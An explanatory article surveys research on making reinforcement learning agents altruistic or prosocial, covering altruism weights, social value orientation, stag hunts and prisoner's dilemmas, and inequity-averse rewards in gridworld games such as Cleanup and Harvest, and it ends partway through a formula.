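# Teaching altruism and prosocial behaviour to reinforcement learning agents

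## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to be altruistic?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each step, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Most agents have a task of their own, such as winning a game or escaping a maze. A smaller line of research tries to train agents whose actions benefit another agent or a person. Researchers call these agents altruistic, prosocial or kind, and test them mostly in gridworlds (boards of square cells on which agents move one cell at a time) and other small games.

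Altruistic agents interest people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on the goals and values of the people they serve. Nobody can write out in full what those people want, and an agent with a general tendency to benefit others might need less instruction. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes altruistic behaviour as a possible step towards value alignment, and *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) proposes altruism as a remedy for misaligned values.

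### The door and the apple

In one example, two agents move on a grid divided down the middle by a wall with one door. On each step, an agent can move to a free neighbouring cell or stay where it is. One agent, the recipient, starts on the left. The other, the helper, starts on the right, where there is a switch that only the helper can work. The door is open only while the helper stands on the switch cell. An apple also lies on the right, and only the recipient can eat it. The layout comes from a test environment that Franzmeyer and colleagues built, in which the recipient is called the "leader".

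A *state* is a full description of the grid at one moment: where each agent stands, whether the door is open, whether the apple is still there. The *reward* is the number an agent receives after each step. For the recipient it is 1 on the step when it eats the apple and 0 on every other step. The *return* is the sum of an agent's rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

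G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9. If the door is open when the recipient gets there, and the recipient eats the apple on the sixth step, its return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the helper wanders about first and the recipient eats the apple on the tenth step, the return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. If the door never opens, the return is 0. So the helper's movements largely determine the return the recipient can get, although the recipient's reward contains no term for the helper.

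A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, typically a probability for each action in each state. Training changes the policy so that the return rises on average.

A *Markov game* models several agents acting in a shared environment. It consists of a set of states, the actions open to each agent, the rules by which the state changes, and a separate reward function for each agent. Littman proposed the model in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) because the standard single-agent model can represent other agents only as fixed parts of the environment. He studied only two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Because this restriction rules out cooperation, as he acknowledged, research on altruism needs the general form of the model.

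We haven't yet specified the helper's reward in the door scene. The helper gets no reward from the apple, and if it receives 0 on every step, every policy gives it the same return, so training has no basis for favouring one policy over another. The helper might still step onto the switch, but only by chance. Someone has to write a reward function that gives the helper a higher return for holding the door.

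Using reward to make an agent altruistic assumes that an aim such as "help the recipient" can be expressed as a reward. This is a specific case of the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify the conditions that goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. Most work on altruistic agents proceeds as if helping meets these conditions.

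### Three senses of altruism

Suppose that the helper ends up on the switch and the recipient gets its apple. Was the helper altruistic? That depends on which of three things the word means:

- **Altruistic behaviour** is behaviour that benefits another, sometimes at a cost to the actor.
- **An altruistic objective** is one that gives positive weight to another's welfare. The quantity that training pushes the agent to maximise goes up when the other does better.
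- **An altruistic motive** is concern for another for its own sake.

Altruistic behaviour is the least demanding of these, though its definition varies. *Altruism across disciplines* (Clavien and Chapuisat, 2012) limits the term "behavioural altruism" to acts that cost the actor something and for which the actor can foresee no compensation. Other authors require only that the recipient benefit, and reinforcement learning researchers mostly follow this looser usage. Under either definition the actor's reasons are irrelevant, so a mother bear that risks her life for her cubs is behaving altruistically whatever her motives, if she has any.

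An altruistic objective is something that a designer can write down. For two agents the simplest form is

R = r(helper) + λ · r(recipient)

where R is the reward on which the helper trains, the two small r's are what the helper and the recipient each receive on their own account, and λ (lambda) is the *altruism weight*. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this form and, in larger groups, apply the weight to the average reward of all the others. At λ = 0 the agent's objective ignores everyone else. At λ = 1 the others' reward counts as much as its own, and below zero their gain counts as its loss. Suppose the grid also holds a berry worth 0.4 to the helper, in a far corner, and there is time either to fetch the berry or to hold the door. Leaving discounting aside, a helper that maximises R fetches the berry if λ is below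 0.4 and holds the door if λ is above it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* distinguishes instrumental desires from ultimate ones. Someone who wants an espresso, and believes the best espresso is on Main Street, comes to want to go to Main Street. That desire is instrumental, since it exists only because the person wants coffee. An ultimate desire is one held for its own sake. On the standard philosophical account, an altruistic motive is an ultimate desire for another's well-being. A person who helps a neighbour in the hope of a favour later wants the neighbour's welfare only instrumentally. So a stable preference for another's welfare does not establish an altruistic motive, even if the person makes sacrifices to act on it, because the preference may rest on the expectation of pleasure or profit.

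The door scene shows that an agent can behave altruistically without an altruistic objective or motive. Suppose the helper receives a reward of 1 for every step that it stands on the switch cell. Training will send it to the switch and keep it there, so the door will stay open and the recipient will eat. This is altruistic behaviour, but the objective contains no term for the recipient, so λ is 0. The helper's best policy would be the same if the recipient were removed from the grid. The training also gives no grounds for attributing an altruistic motive to the helper, because the reward doesn't depend on how the recipient fares.

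If the helper instead receives a reward of 1 when the recipient eats the apple, and 0 otherwise, its objective is altruistic by construction. After training, it may still move on the original grid exactly as the helper rewarded for standing on the switch does. Telling them apart requires changing the situation, for instance by putting the apple on the recipient's side of the wall. The helper rewarded for standing on the switch will still go to it, but a helper rewarded when the recipient eats, and trained on both kinds of grid, gains no reward by doing so.

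An altruistic objective does not guarantee altruistic behaviour. Early in training, a helper rewarded when the recipient gets an apple moves as aimlessly as any other untrained agent, and the recipient gets no apple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Altruism* describes a similar case in humans, where a person can act out of real concern for someone but wrongly believe she is doing them any good.

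Does the helper paid for the recipient's meal have an altruistic motive? The designer wrote the recipient's reward into the objective, but the objective belongs to the training procedure. What training leaves behind is a policy, a rule that takes situations to actions. It is a further claim that this rule amounts to an ultimate desire for anything, and a few dozen cells and a switch provide very little on which to base it. (Whether training by reward makes an agent selfish by definition is a separate dispute.)

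Papers on altruistic agents tend to mix these senses. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* defines altruism in the usual way, as a motivation to improve others' well-being for its own sake, but then proposes an agent with an altruistic objective, which is to maximise the reward functions of all the individuals it knows. Villin and Dimitrakakis take a definition from psychology that covers any behaviour that increases another's welfare, and model it as a weight. Franzmeyer and colleagues write about behaviour intended to benefit others, but measure how well the other agent does. Economists mix the senses too. Clavien and Chapuisat point out that Fehr and Fischbacher, two experimental economists, give a purely behavioural definition and appeal to "altruistic motives" on the same page. This may be harmless in engineering, but it matters when somebody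 reports that an agent "learned altruism", because a finding that the recipient ate more apples is about altruistic behaviour and not the motive behind it.

### Helping tasks and social dilemmas

One of the two settings in the experiments is the *pure helping task*, such as the door scene, in which the helper has no goal of its own and the experimenter scores it by the recipient's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues use this reward only for scoring and train the helper without access to it. They can score the helper this way because they built the recipient and can read its reward directly, which nobody can do with a person.

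A pure helping task measures how well an agent helps, but not whether it would give something up to help, because the helper has nothing to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and rings the box office so that someone else can have the seat. His motive may be wholly altruistic, though he sacrifices nothing. An agent with no berry to fetch also gives up nothing when it holds a door open for another agent, so its help doesn't show what it would do if there were a berry to fetch.

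A *social dilemma* adds the missing stake. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all do so. The door scene becomes one if each agent has an orchard behind a door that only the other can open. An agent that holds the door lets the other pick three apples, but loses one apple that it could have picked in the meantime. If both hold, each ends up with three apples. If neither does, each has one. If only one holds, it gets nothing and the other gets four. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets one more apple by not holding the door. But if both agents reason this way, each ends up with one apple instead of three.

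In a social dilemma, an agent gives up some reward to help, which makes its help more informative than help in a pure helping task. But if the same two agents meet repeatedly, an agent with λ = 0 may learn to hold the door because the other then returns the service. Clavien and Chapuisat would not count that even as behavioural altruism if the agent could foresee the return. Villin and Dimitrakakis go further and warn that the same behaviour could stem from a desire to help, to harm or to manipulate. A high rate of door-holding in a social dilemma is therefore good evidence that the agents have found a way to cooperate, but weak evidence about how much weight either agent's objective gives to the other agent.

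### Why helpers need a proxy reward

In the grid, the designer defines the recipient's welfare as a number, but human welfare has no such ready-made measure. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that human goals can be hard to express fully and may be ambiguous or even contradictory. A designer could label the helper's right action at every step or have the helper imitate demonstrations, but the researchers judge that these methods do not scale easily because they need either a lot of supervision or carefully crafted rewards that are easy to get wrong.

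A designer who wants an agent to benefit a person therefore has to use a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for the outcome the designer wants. The proxy could be the person's approval, the number of places the person can reach, or progress towards the person's inferred goal. Even the recipient's apple is a proxy if the result is meant to apply to human welfare, because the recipient is a coloured square, which no one thinks benefits from eating.

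The choice of proxy depends partly on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what well-being consists in from what a person needs to obtain it, and compares this to breakfast, which consists of cereal, juice and coffee but requires spoons and mugs. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists in, and much of it is hard to observe. Proxies therefore tend to measure the things people need to obtain well-being, which are easier to count.

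An open door is useful to the recipient only when it leads to something the recipient wants. Suppose we reward the helper for every step on which the door is open. In the original grid, the recipient eats because its apple is on the far side of the door. If we move the apple to the near side, the open door is worth nothing to the recipient, but the helper still collects the same reward. The reward for standing on the switch was already a crude proxy of this kind. A designer who watched only the original grid would not have discovered this from the results.

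## What happens when another agent's reward is added to the agent's own?

A simulation records every agent's reward, so a designer using one can train with the other agent's actual reward and put off looking for a proxy. The agent then maximizes the weighted sum from the door scene, r(self) + λ · r(other), using the same learning algorithm as before.

Researchers write this objective in several ways. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) gives the agent's own reward a weight of 1 − α and its partner's a weight of α. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which policy is best, so α corresponds to λ = α/(1 − α), and α = 0.5 gives λ = 1. No finite λ corresponds to α = 1, where the agent's own reward has zero weight.

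*Social value orientation* (SVO), a measure that social psychologists use for people's concern for others, turns the two weights into an angle. Put the agent's own reward on the horizontal axis of a graph and the average reward of the others on the vertical axis. An agent with angle φ then maximises

cos φ · r(self) + sin φ · r(others)

which amounts to λ = tan φ. At 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° the two quantities have equal weight, and at 90° only the others' reward counts. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gives the boundaries by which psychologists classify people: competitive below −12.04°, individualist from there to 22.45°, prosocial up to 57.15°, and altruistic beyond that. In terms of λ, the prosocial band runs from about 0.41 to 1.55.

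Because this formula averages the other agents' rewards, an agent at 45° in a group of five gives each of the other four only a quarter of the weight it gives itself. To weight every member equally, it would need an angle of about 76°.

### A prisoner's dilemma

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Take these payoffs, with the row agent's first:

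| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As with the two orchards, a selfish agent defects whatever it expects the other to do. An altruism weight λ on the other agent's reward can change the row agent's choice. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3λ to the row agent and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when λ is above 2/3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1 + λ, so cooperating is better when λ is above 1/4.

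An agent needs a smaller weight on the other agent's reward to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because it gives up less and the other gains more. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own reward by 1 point and raises the other's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers its own by 2 and raises the other's by 3.

Suppose both agents have λ = 1/2. Each then does best to cooperate if the other defects, and to defect if the other cooperates. Leaving randomised choices aside, the only stable outcomes are those in which one agent cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 5. This is the most unequal result in the table, even though both agents have the same, fairly generous objective, and luck during training decides which one gets 0. Their altruism still raises the total to 5, from the 2 that mutual defection would have produced. But they reach 3 points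 each only if λ is above 2/3 for both.

If an agent with λ = 1 meets a selfish one, the altruist cooperates and gets 0, while the selfish agent defects and gets 5. Cooperating is still the better choice under the altruist's own objective, because it scores 0 + 5 = 5, while defecting would score 1 + 1 = 2. An agent with λ = 0.3 also cooperates with a selfish partner and gets 0.

### Prosocial learners in stag hunts

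The prisoner's dilemma is a hard case for the weighted sum, because a selfish agent never gains by cooperating. In a *stag hunt*, it does gain if the other agent cooperates too. For example, two agents might get a reward of 4 each for hunting stag together, while an agent gets 0 for hunting stag alone and 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes, so the agents could settle on either.

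A selfish agent that expects the other to hunt stag with probability p gets 4p on average from stag and 3 from hare. It should hunt stag only if p is at least 3/4. For an agent with λ = 1, stag is worth 8 if the other comes along and 3 if it doesn't. Hare is worth 3 if the other has gone after the stag, and 6 if both hunt hare. Stag is the better choice when

8p + 3(1 − p) ≥ 3p + 6(1 − p)

which holds from p = 3/8. For any λ in this game the threshold is 3/(4(1 + λ)), so it keeps falling as λ grows but never reaches 0.

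Peysakhovich and Lerer show why the threshold matters for learning. Each agent starts with some belief about its partner, picks the better action given that belief, and revises the belief after seeing what the partner did. If both start above their thresholds, both hunt stag, each sees the other do so, and they stay there. If both start below, they settle on hare in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that each starting belief is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two selfish agents then both start above the threshold in 1/16 of cases and both below it in 9/16. If one of them has λ = 1, the figures are 5/32 and 9/32, and if both do, 25/64 and 9/64. (In the remaining cases the outcome depends on whose belief shifts faster.)

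Even a designer who cares only about her own agent's return has a reason to make it prosocial, because its partner may then learn to hunt stag too, and her agent would get 4 instead of 3. This is the main claim of Peysakhovich and Lerer, who prove that in two-player stag hunts, a higher weight on the other's reward in either agent enlarges the set of starting points that lead to stag. They also recommend keeping this weight, λ, at or below 1. Within this limit, an agent gives up reward only when the other gains at least as much.

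Their experiments partly support the claim. In a simple game that paid 2 for a joint hunt and 1 for foraging, they varied the penalty for hunting alone and compared selfish agents with agents at λ = 1. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though it did not guarantee a joint hunt. Coordination was harder to achieve in larger groups. When five agents formed a star, with one linked to the other four, making the central agent prosocial could greatly raise the chance that the whole group hunted, but when all five were linked to one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the least effort by any of five players determines everyone's payoff, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

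They also built games with many steps, most of them on a 5 × 5 grid. In one, plants are worth 1 point, a stag is worth 5 to each agent if both step on it together, and an agent that steps on it alone loses points. In another, a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents, so each has to trust the other to wait. A single prosocial agent helped in the plant game but made little difference in the stag game, where the stag chases whichever agent is nearest. Early in training, the chased agent tends to run into the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. Whether altruism helps therefore depends on what untrained agents are likely to come across as well as on the payoffs.

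Later work supports the result about stag hunts but suggests it is less specific to altruism. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) models a population in which the level of altruism evolves, and in the stag hunt only agents that always cooperate remain. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026), however, lowers the threshold for hunting stag without any altruism, by making agents more willing to take risks. In a stag hunt paying 5 for a joint stag, 2 for hare and −5 for hunting stag alone, its theory predicts a fall from 0.70 to 0.58. Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula gives 0.35 for an agent with λ = 1 in the same game, so in theory altruism lowers the threshold more. But an agent that hunts stag may be willing to take risks rather than altruistic, which complicates attempts to infer λ from behaviour, such as Villin and Dimitrakakis's.

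A low threshold also hurts the agent when its partner is unreliable. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), learners that settled on stag earned team returns near 60, against about 20 for those that settled on hare. When their partner's behaviour became erratic, the stag hunters lost much of this advantage, while the hare hunters were barely affected. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, an agent with λ = 1 hunts stag even with a partner that does so only half the time and never learns. The agent averages 2 points, when hare would have given it a certain 3. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that the agent earns more by playing selfishly if its partner can't adapt.

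### Populations with different weights

Experiments on larger groups often use two games. In Cleanup, agents collect apples worth 1 point each from an orchard beside a river that slowly fills with pollution. Apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, but cleaning earns nothing and takes the cleaner away from the orchard. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby, so an agent that eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch for everyone.

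In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) used both games to test whether it helps if agents differ in social value orientation. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play episodes of 1,000 steps. For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, whose angles followed normal distributions with means between 15° and 75° and standard deviations between about 6° and 11°.

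Their agents do not maximise the weighted sum. Each agent has a target angle, compares it with the angle that the group's rewards actually form, and loses reward in proportion to the gap:

U = r(self) − w · |target angle − observed angle|

Maximising a sum of rewards and aiming for a target angle can rank the same outcomes in opposite orders. In one outcome, everyone receives 1. In another, the agent receives 1 and the others receive 3 each. An agent maximising a sum with λ = 1 prefers the second outcome, while an agent with a target of 45° prefers the first, because 45° means equal rewards.

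The table shows some of the average results. Return is the group's total reward, and equality runs from 0, where one agent receives everything, to 1, where all receive the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
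| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists at 90° earned the highest total reward in HarvestPatch, but a few of them received nearly all of it. Although every agent's objective favoured reward for the others, someone had to eat the apples for the group to earn anything, and a small minority specialised in doing so. McKee and colleagues therefore also looked at the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 and 4.2, respectively.

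They credit diversity for this, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of the average angle. The most successful mixed populations differed from every uniform one in both average angle and spread, because no uniform population was tested at 75°. Such a population might have done just as well. Mixed and uniform populations with the same average angle, 45°, differed little in total return. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread went with a higher median return only in HarvestPatch, and mainly when the average angle was high.

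The evidence on individual agents is firmer. In one high-performing mixed population per game, agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river and more often left the last apple in a patch alone. Here a more altruistic objective went with more altruistic behaviour, at least within the group the agents had trained in.

The plain weighted sum did not avoid the unequal division of labour when Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested it for *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. In Cleanup with five agents, they added the others' average reward, smoothed over time, to each agent's own. The group collected 1,530 apples, the most of any design they tried, but its poorest member got none, and the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning.

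Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, found the same split in pairs. When they paid both agents the group's average reward, all ten training runs produced one cleaner and one free rider. So did all ten runs with selfish agents, which means that altruism did not cause the division of labour. It did raise the group's reward from 0.12 to 0.18 per step, but equality fell from 0.34 to 0.06. (Adding a preference for fairness got both agents cleaning in nine runs out of ten.)

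In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much weight agents must put on each other's rewards for the group to do well. They trained seven agents selfishly, then had them share a fixed fraction of their rewards, which they increased in steps. In an environment closely related to HarvestPatch, the group's average return rose from 295 to 540 when the weight on each co-player went from a third to 0.4 of an agent's weight on itself. Cleanup needed a weight of 0.5, though 0.4 came close, with a return of 4,173 compared with 4,613. So a group can do as well as it would with a fully shared reward while each agent still gives its own reward much more weight than any single co-player's.

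Sharing rewards made no difference in a third game, in which agents eat mushrooms that benefit either themselves or the group. The researchers found that this game was not a true dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even selfish agents do best by eating the ones that benefit everyone. When altruism fails to help in an experiment, the design of the game may therefore be the cause. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) have since rebuilt nine such games in *SocialJax*, which includes both McKee's objective and reward sharing and runs at least 50 times faster than the earlier standard suite. That should make the missing comparisons faster to run.

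### Hidden rewards, mismatched scales and exploitation

Outside a simulation, an agent rarely has access to another's reward. Companies that build competing vehicles, for instance, have no reason to publish their vehicles' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues reply that an agent can estimate another's reward. Each of their agents learns a model of its own reward and applies that model to what it sees another agent go through. In one of their games, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 point each, so that the rest can leave through a door and collect 10 points each. Selfish agents never learn to pull the lever. An agent that has earned 10 points at the door can predict what another gains there, and some groups trained this way reached the best possible total of 17 points per episode.

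The estimates were less successful in an apple-harvesting game with seven agents. Agents using the best version earned twice the selfish agents' return, but less than agents that saw the true rewards. Although the method withholds the others' rewards, each agent still receives their observations and actions during training, and in the main experiments the same events reward everyone equally.

Even when an agent can see another's reward, adding it to its own mostly adds noise if the agent's actions hardly affect that reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that this slows learning, as do Wei and colleagues.

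The sum also assumes that a point of reward is worth the same to every agent. Recording the other agent's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma in units a tenth of the size, so that 5 becomes 50, doesn't change the situation, but it lowers the weights at which the agent starts to cooperate from 1/4 and 2/3 to 1/40 and 1/15. A value of λ is therefore meaningful only once the relative scale of the two rewards is fixed.

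Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, add logarithms of payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves. Their purpose is fairness, but the change also removes the problem of units. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten only adds a constant to their logarithms, and a constant does not affect which action is best. If T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and S the payoff for cooperating alone, mutual cooperation becomes stable at a weight of

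(log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

where the plain sum requires (T − R)/(R − S).

The logarithm is defined only for payoffs above zero, so we have to add a constant to the example's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the threshold depends on that constant. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a threshold of about 0.29, and adding 10 gives about 0.55. The plain sum gives 2/3 in both cases. Xu and colleagues have in effect replaced the choice of a unit with the choice of a zero point, which is no easier to justify when the rewards stand for human welfare.

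An agent that estimates others' rewards from its own automatically puts them all on one scale, but that scale is based on its own rewards. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Cleanup by making an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents and 1 point to the rest. The groups kept cooperating, but the agents that valued apples more did not get a larger share of them. The same was true of agents that saw the actual rewards, so better estimates would not have solved the problem.

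The most familiar objection is that a selfish partner can exploit the agent. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) states as a general rule that rational agents will exploit one that cooperates unconditionally. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer list exploitation among the drawbacks of their own method. How much it matters depends on what the agent is for. A score of 0 is no loss if the helper's points stand for nothing that anyone values, but if they stand for its owner's money, the owner will object, and the selfish partner will have learned that defection is rewarded.

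With these payoffs, no weight makes the agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, because the weight would have to be both above 2/3 and below 1/4. Such a weight can exist with other payoffs. For example, if temptation pays 4, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 2 and lone cooperation 0, any weight between 1/3 and 1 works. Two agents with λ = 1/2 then face a stag hunt, and neither will cooperate with a partner it expects to defect. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance can't be sure that such a weight exists.

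The usual remedy is to make an agent's cooperation depend on what the other agent has done. *Tit-for-tat*, the best-known rule of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move. Over ten rounds against an agent that always defects, it gets 9 points and the defector gets 14, whereas an unconditional altruist would get 0 and the defector 50. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes how Lerer and Peysakhovich extended the idea to games with many steps, using agents that learn one cooperative and one defecting policy and switch between them according to how the other behaves.

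This rule protects the agent, but the protection doesn't come from λ, and a selfish agent could follow the same rule. The rule can also conflict with an altruistic objective. If an agent with λ = 1 defects against a defector, its score for that round drops from 5 to 2, which is worthwhile only if it leads the partner to cooperate in later rounds.

Willis and colleagues protect agents in another way, by making reward sharing a contract that binds every agent. One of their agents became a full-time cleaner and harvested no apples, but still received a share of everyone else's. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that each hand over half of their payoff will both cooperate and get 3. A selfish agent facing another selfish agent would otherwise get 1, so it gains by signing. If it faced an unconditional altruist, it would already get 5 and have no reason to sign.

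## Do rewards modelled on human social emotions work better?

An agent with a fixed altruism weight values another agent's gain equally whether that agent is far ahead or has nothing, and whether it cooperates or exploits others. People take these differences into account. In the *dictator game*, a subject can share a sum of money with an anonymous stranger or keep it all, and most give away between 10% and 50%. In other experiments, people pay to punish free riders. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained such behaviour by *inequity aversion*, a dislike of having more or less than others. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) turned Fehr and Schmidt's formula into a reward for reinforcement learning agents.

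### Two penalties for inequality

For agent i in a group of N, the formula is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over all the other agents j. The term with α is a penalty for having less than others, and the term with β is a penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues describe the two as simplified models of envy and guilt. (This α is unrelated to the α that Peysakhovich and Lerer use for the weight on a partner's reward.)

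In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, inequity aversion can make an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, which no altruism weight can do. Suppose α, the weight on earning less than the other agent, and β, the weight on earning more, are both 0.5. If the other agent cooperates, defecting is worth 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.5, less than the 1 from defecting. Any β above 0.4 has this effect, whatever α is. Two such agents face a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so they may still end up defecting, but neither is easy to exploit.

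With a single partner, this objective is altruistic only when the agent is ahead. The agent's utility is then (1 − β) times its own reward plus β times the partner's, which corresponds to an altruism weight of β/(1 − β). When the agent is behind, the partner's reward has a weight of −α, so the agent's utility rises when the partner's reward falls.

In a game with many steps, agents rarely collect rewards at the same moment. An agent that ate an apple one step ago would look no better off than one that has eaten nothing all day. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time. Each agent's *reward trace* e follows the rule

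eₜ = d · eₜ₋₁ + rₜ

where d is the discount factor multiplied by a second constant. The traces replace the rewards in the two penalties, while the first term remains the agent's actual reward. Every agent can also see everyone's trace on every step.

Because of the trace, even a small β can have a large effect. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With that β, an apple worth 1 brings a penalty of only 0.05 at first, but an agent that stays ahead of everyone is penalised again on each step, by a shrinking amount, until the apple has faded from its trace. If d were 0.95, the penalties would add up to 0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 1, the full value of the apple.

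### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties in Cleanup and Harvest, with five agents per game. Each agent sees only a 15 × 15 window of the map around itself.

In this version of Cleanup, each episode starts with the river just too dirty for apples to grow, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned the river. The game is a *public goods* dilemma, in which an agent gives up some of its own reward to provide something that everyone shares.

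Harvest, which is closely related to HarvestPatch, is a *commons* dilemma, in which agents are tempted to use up something they share. At each step, an empty cell has a 5% chance of regrowing an apple if there are three or more apples within two cells of it. The chance falls to 2% with two apples nearby, 0.5% with one, and zero with none.

Agents in both games can also fine each other with a beam that takes 1 point from the agent firing it and 50 from the target. The researchers checked that the games are dilemmas by training some agents that could not clean, or could not pick apples in sparse areas, and comparing what cooperators and defectors earned.

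Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups where all five agents had the guilt penalty (β), two of them cleaned steadily and the group's return rose far above that of selfish agents. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by eating less, but cleaning reduces it faster because it makes more apples grow for the others. Envy did not help in this game. An envious agent can fine a free rider, but the fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

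In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. Cooperation there means leaving apples alone, and whether to leave a given apple depends on a layout that changes from step to step, so guilt is an unreliable signal. Envy brought a much larger improvement, and a single envious agent was enough. That agent falls behind when others over-harvest, and it can close the gap by fining them, which takes little of its own reward. The others then learn to avoid the behaviour that attracts fines. Guilt restrains only the agents that have it, so nearly the whole group needs to have it.

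The envious agent's behaviour benefits the group, although its objective counts the others' gains as its own losses. The behaviour also wastes reward. Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost huge amounts to fines, so the number of apples eaten rose by much more than the points earned.

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the inequity penalties, and the benefit disappeared in both Cleanup and Harvest. In these games, selfish actions bring immediate rewards, but the damage comes much later. A learning algorithm has trouble connecting an apple eaten now with a bare orchard hundreds of steps later. The inequity penalty, which they call an "early warning system", arrives soon after the selfish act, so training can connect the two. If they are right, the emotion-like terms work partly as a training aid, and a designer could get some of the same benefit from any signal that promptly penalises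 over-harvesting. However, a delayed signal is harder to learn from in any task, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect comes from timing and how much from the preference for equality.

Hughes and colleagues isolated the preference in a smaller experiment, with two agents in separate rooms connected only by a button. In one version, all the apples started in the left-hand room, and the agent there could press the button to send whatever it hadn't eaten to the other room. Selfish agents never pressed it, but agents with the guilt penalty did, even though pressing it could only reduce their own supply. In another version, the agent with fewer apples could press the button to destroy the richer agent's remaining apples, and envious agents did so even though they gained nothing by it.

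Inequity aversion has worked less well in other researchers' experiments. When Wei and colleagues trained pairs of inequity-averse agents in Cleanup, both agents cleaned in only two of ten runs, and the group earned 0.14 points per step, hardly more than the 0.12 that selfish pairs earned. When Mohamed and colleagues used a seven-agent version of Harvest, the average group return was −1,935 because the agents almost stopped harvesting or fined one another. Hughes and colleagues list further limits: groups of guilty agents are easy to exploit, the penalties depend on past rewards and not on what is likely to happen next, and a designer has to choose how many agents should have each penalty.

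### Repairing the penalties

Wei and colleagues try to combine the strengths of altruism and fairness. In their experiments the plain weighted sum got more cleaning done but left it all to one agent, while inequity aversion divided the apples more evenly without getting more cleaning done. Their agents maximise

u = (α · R(self)^ρ + (1 − α) · R(other)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

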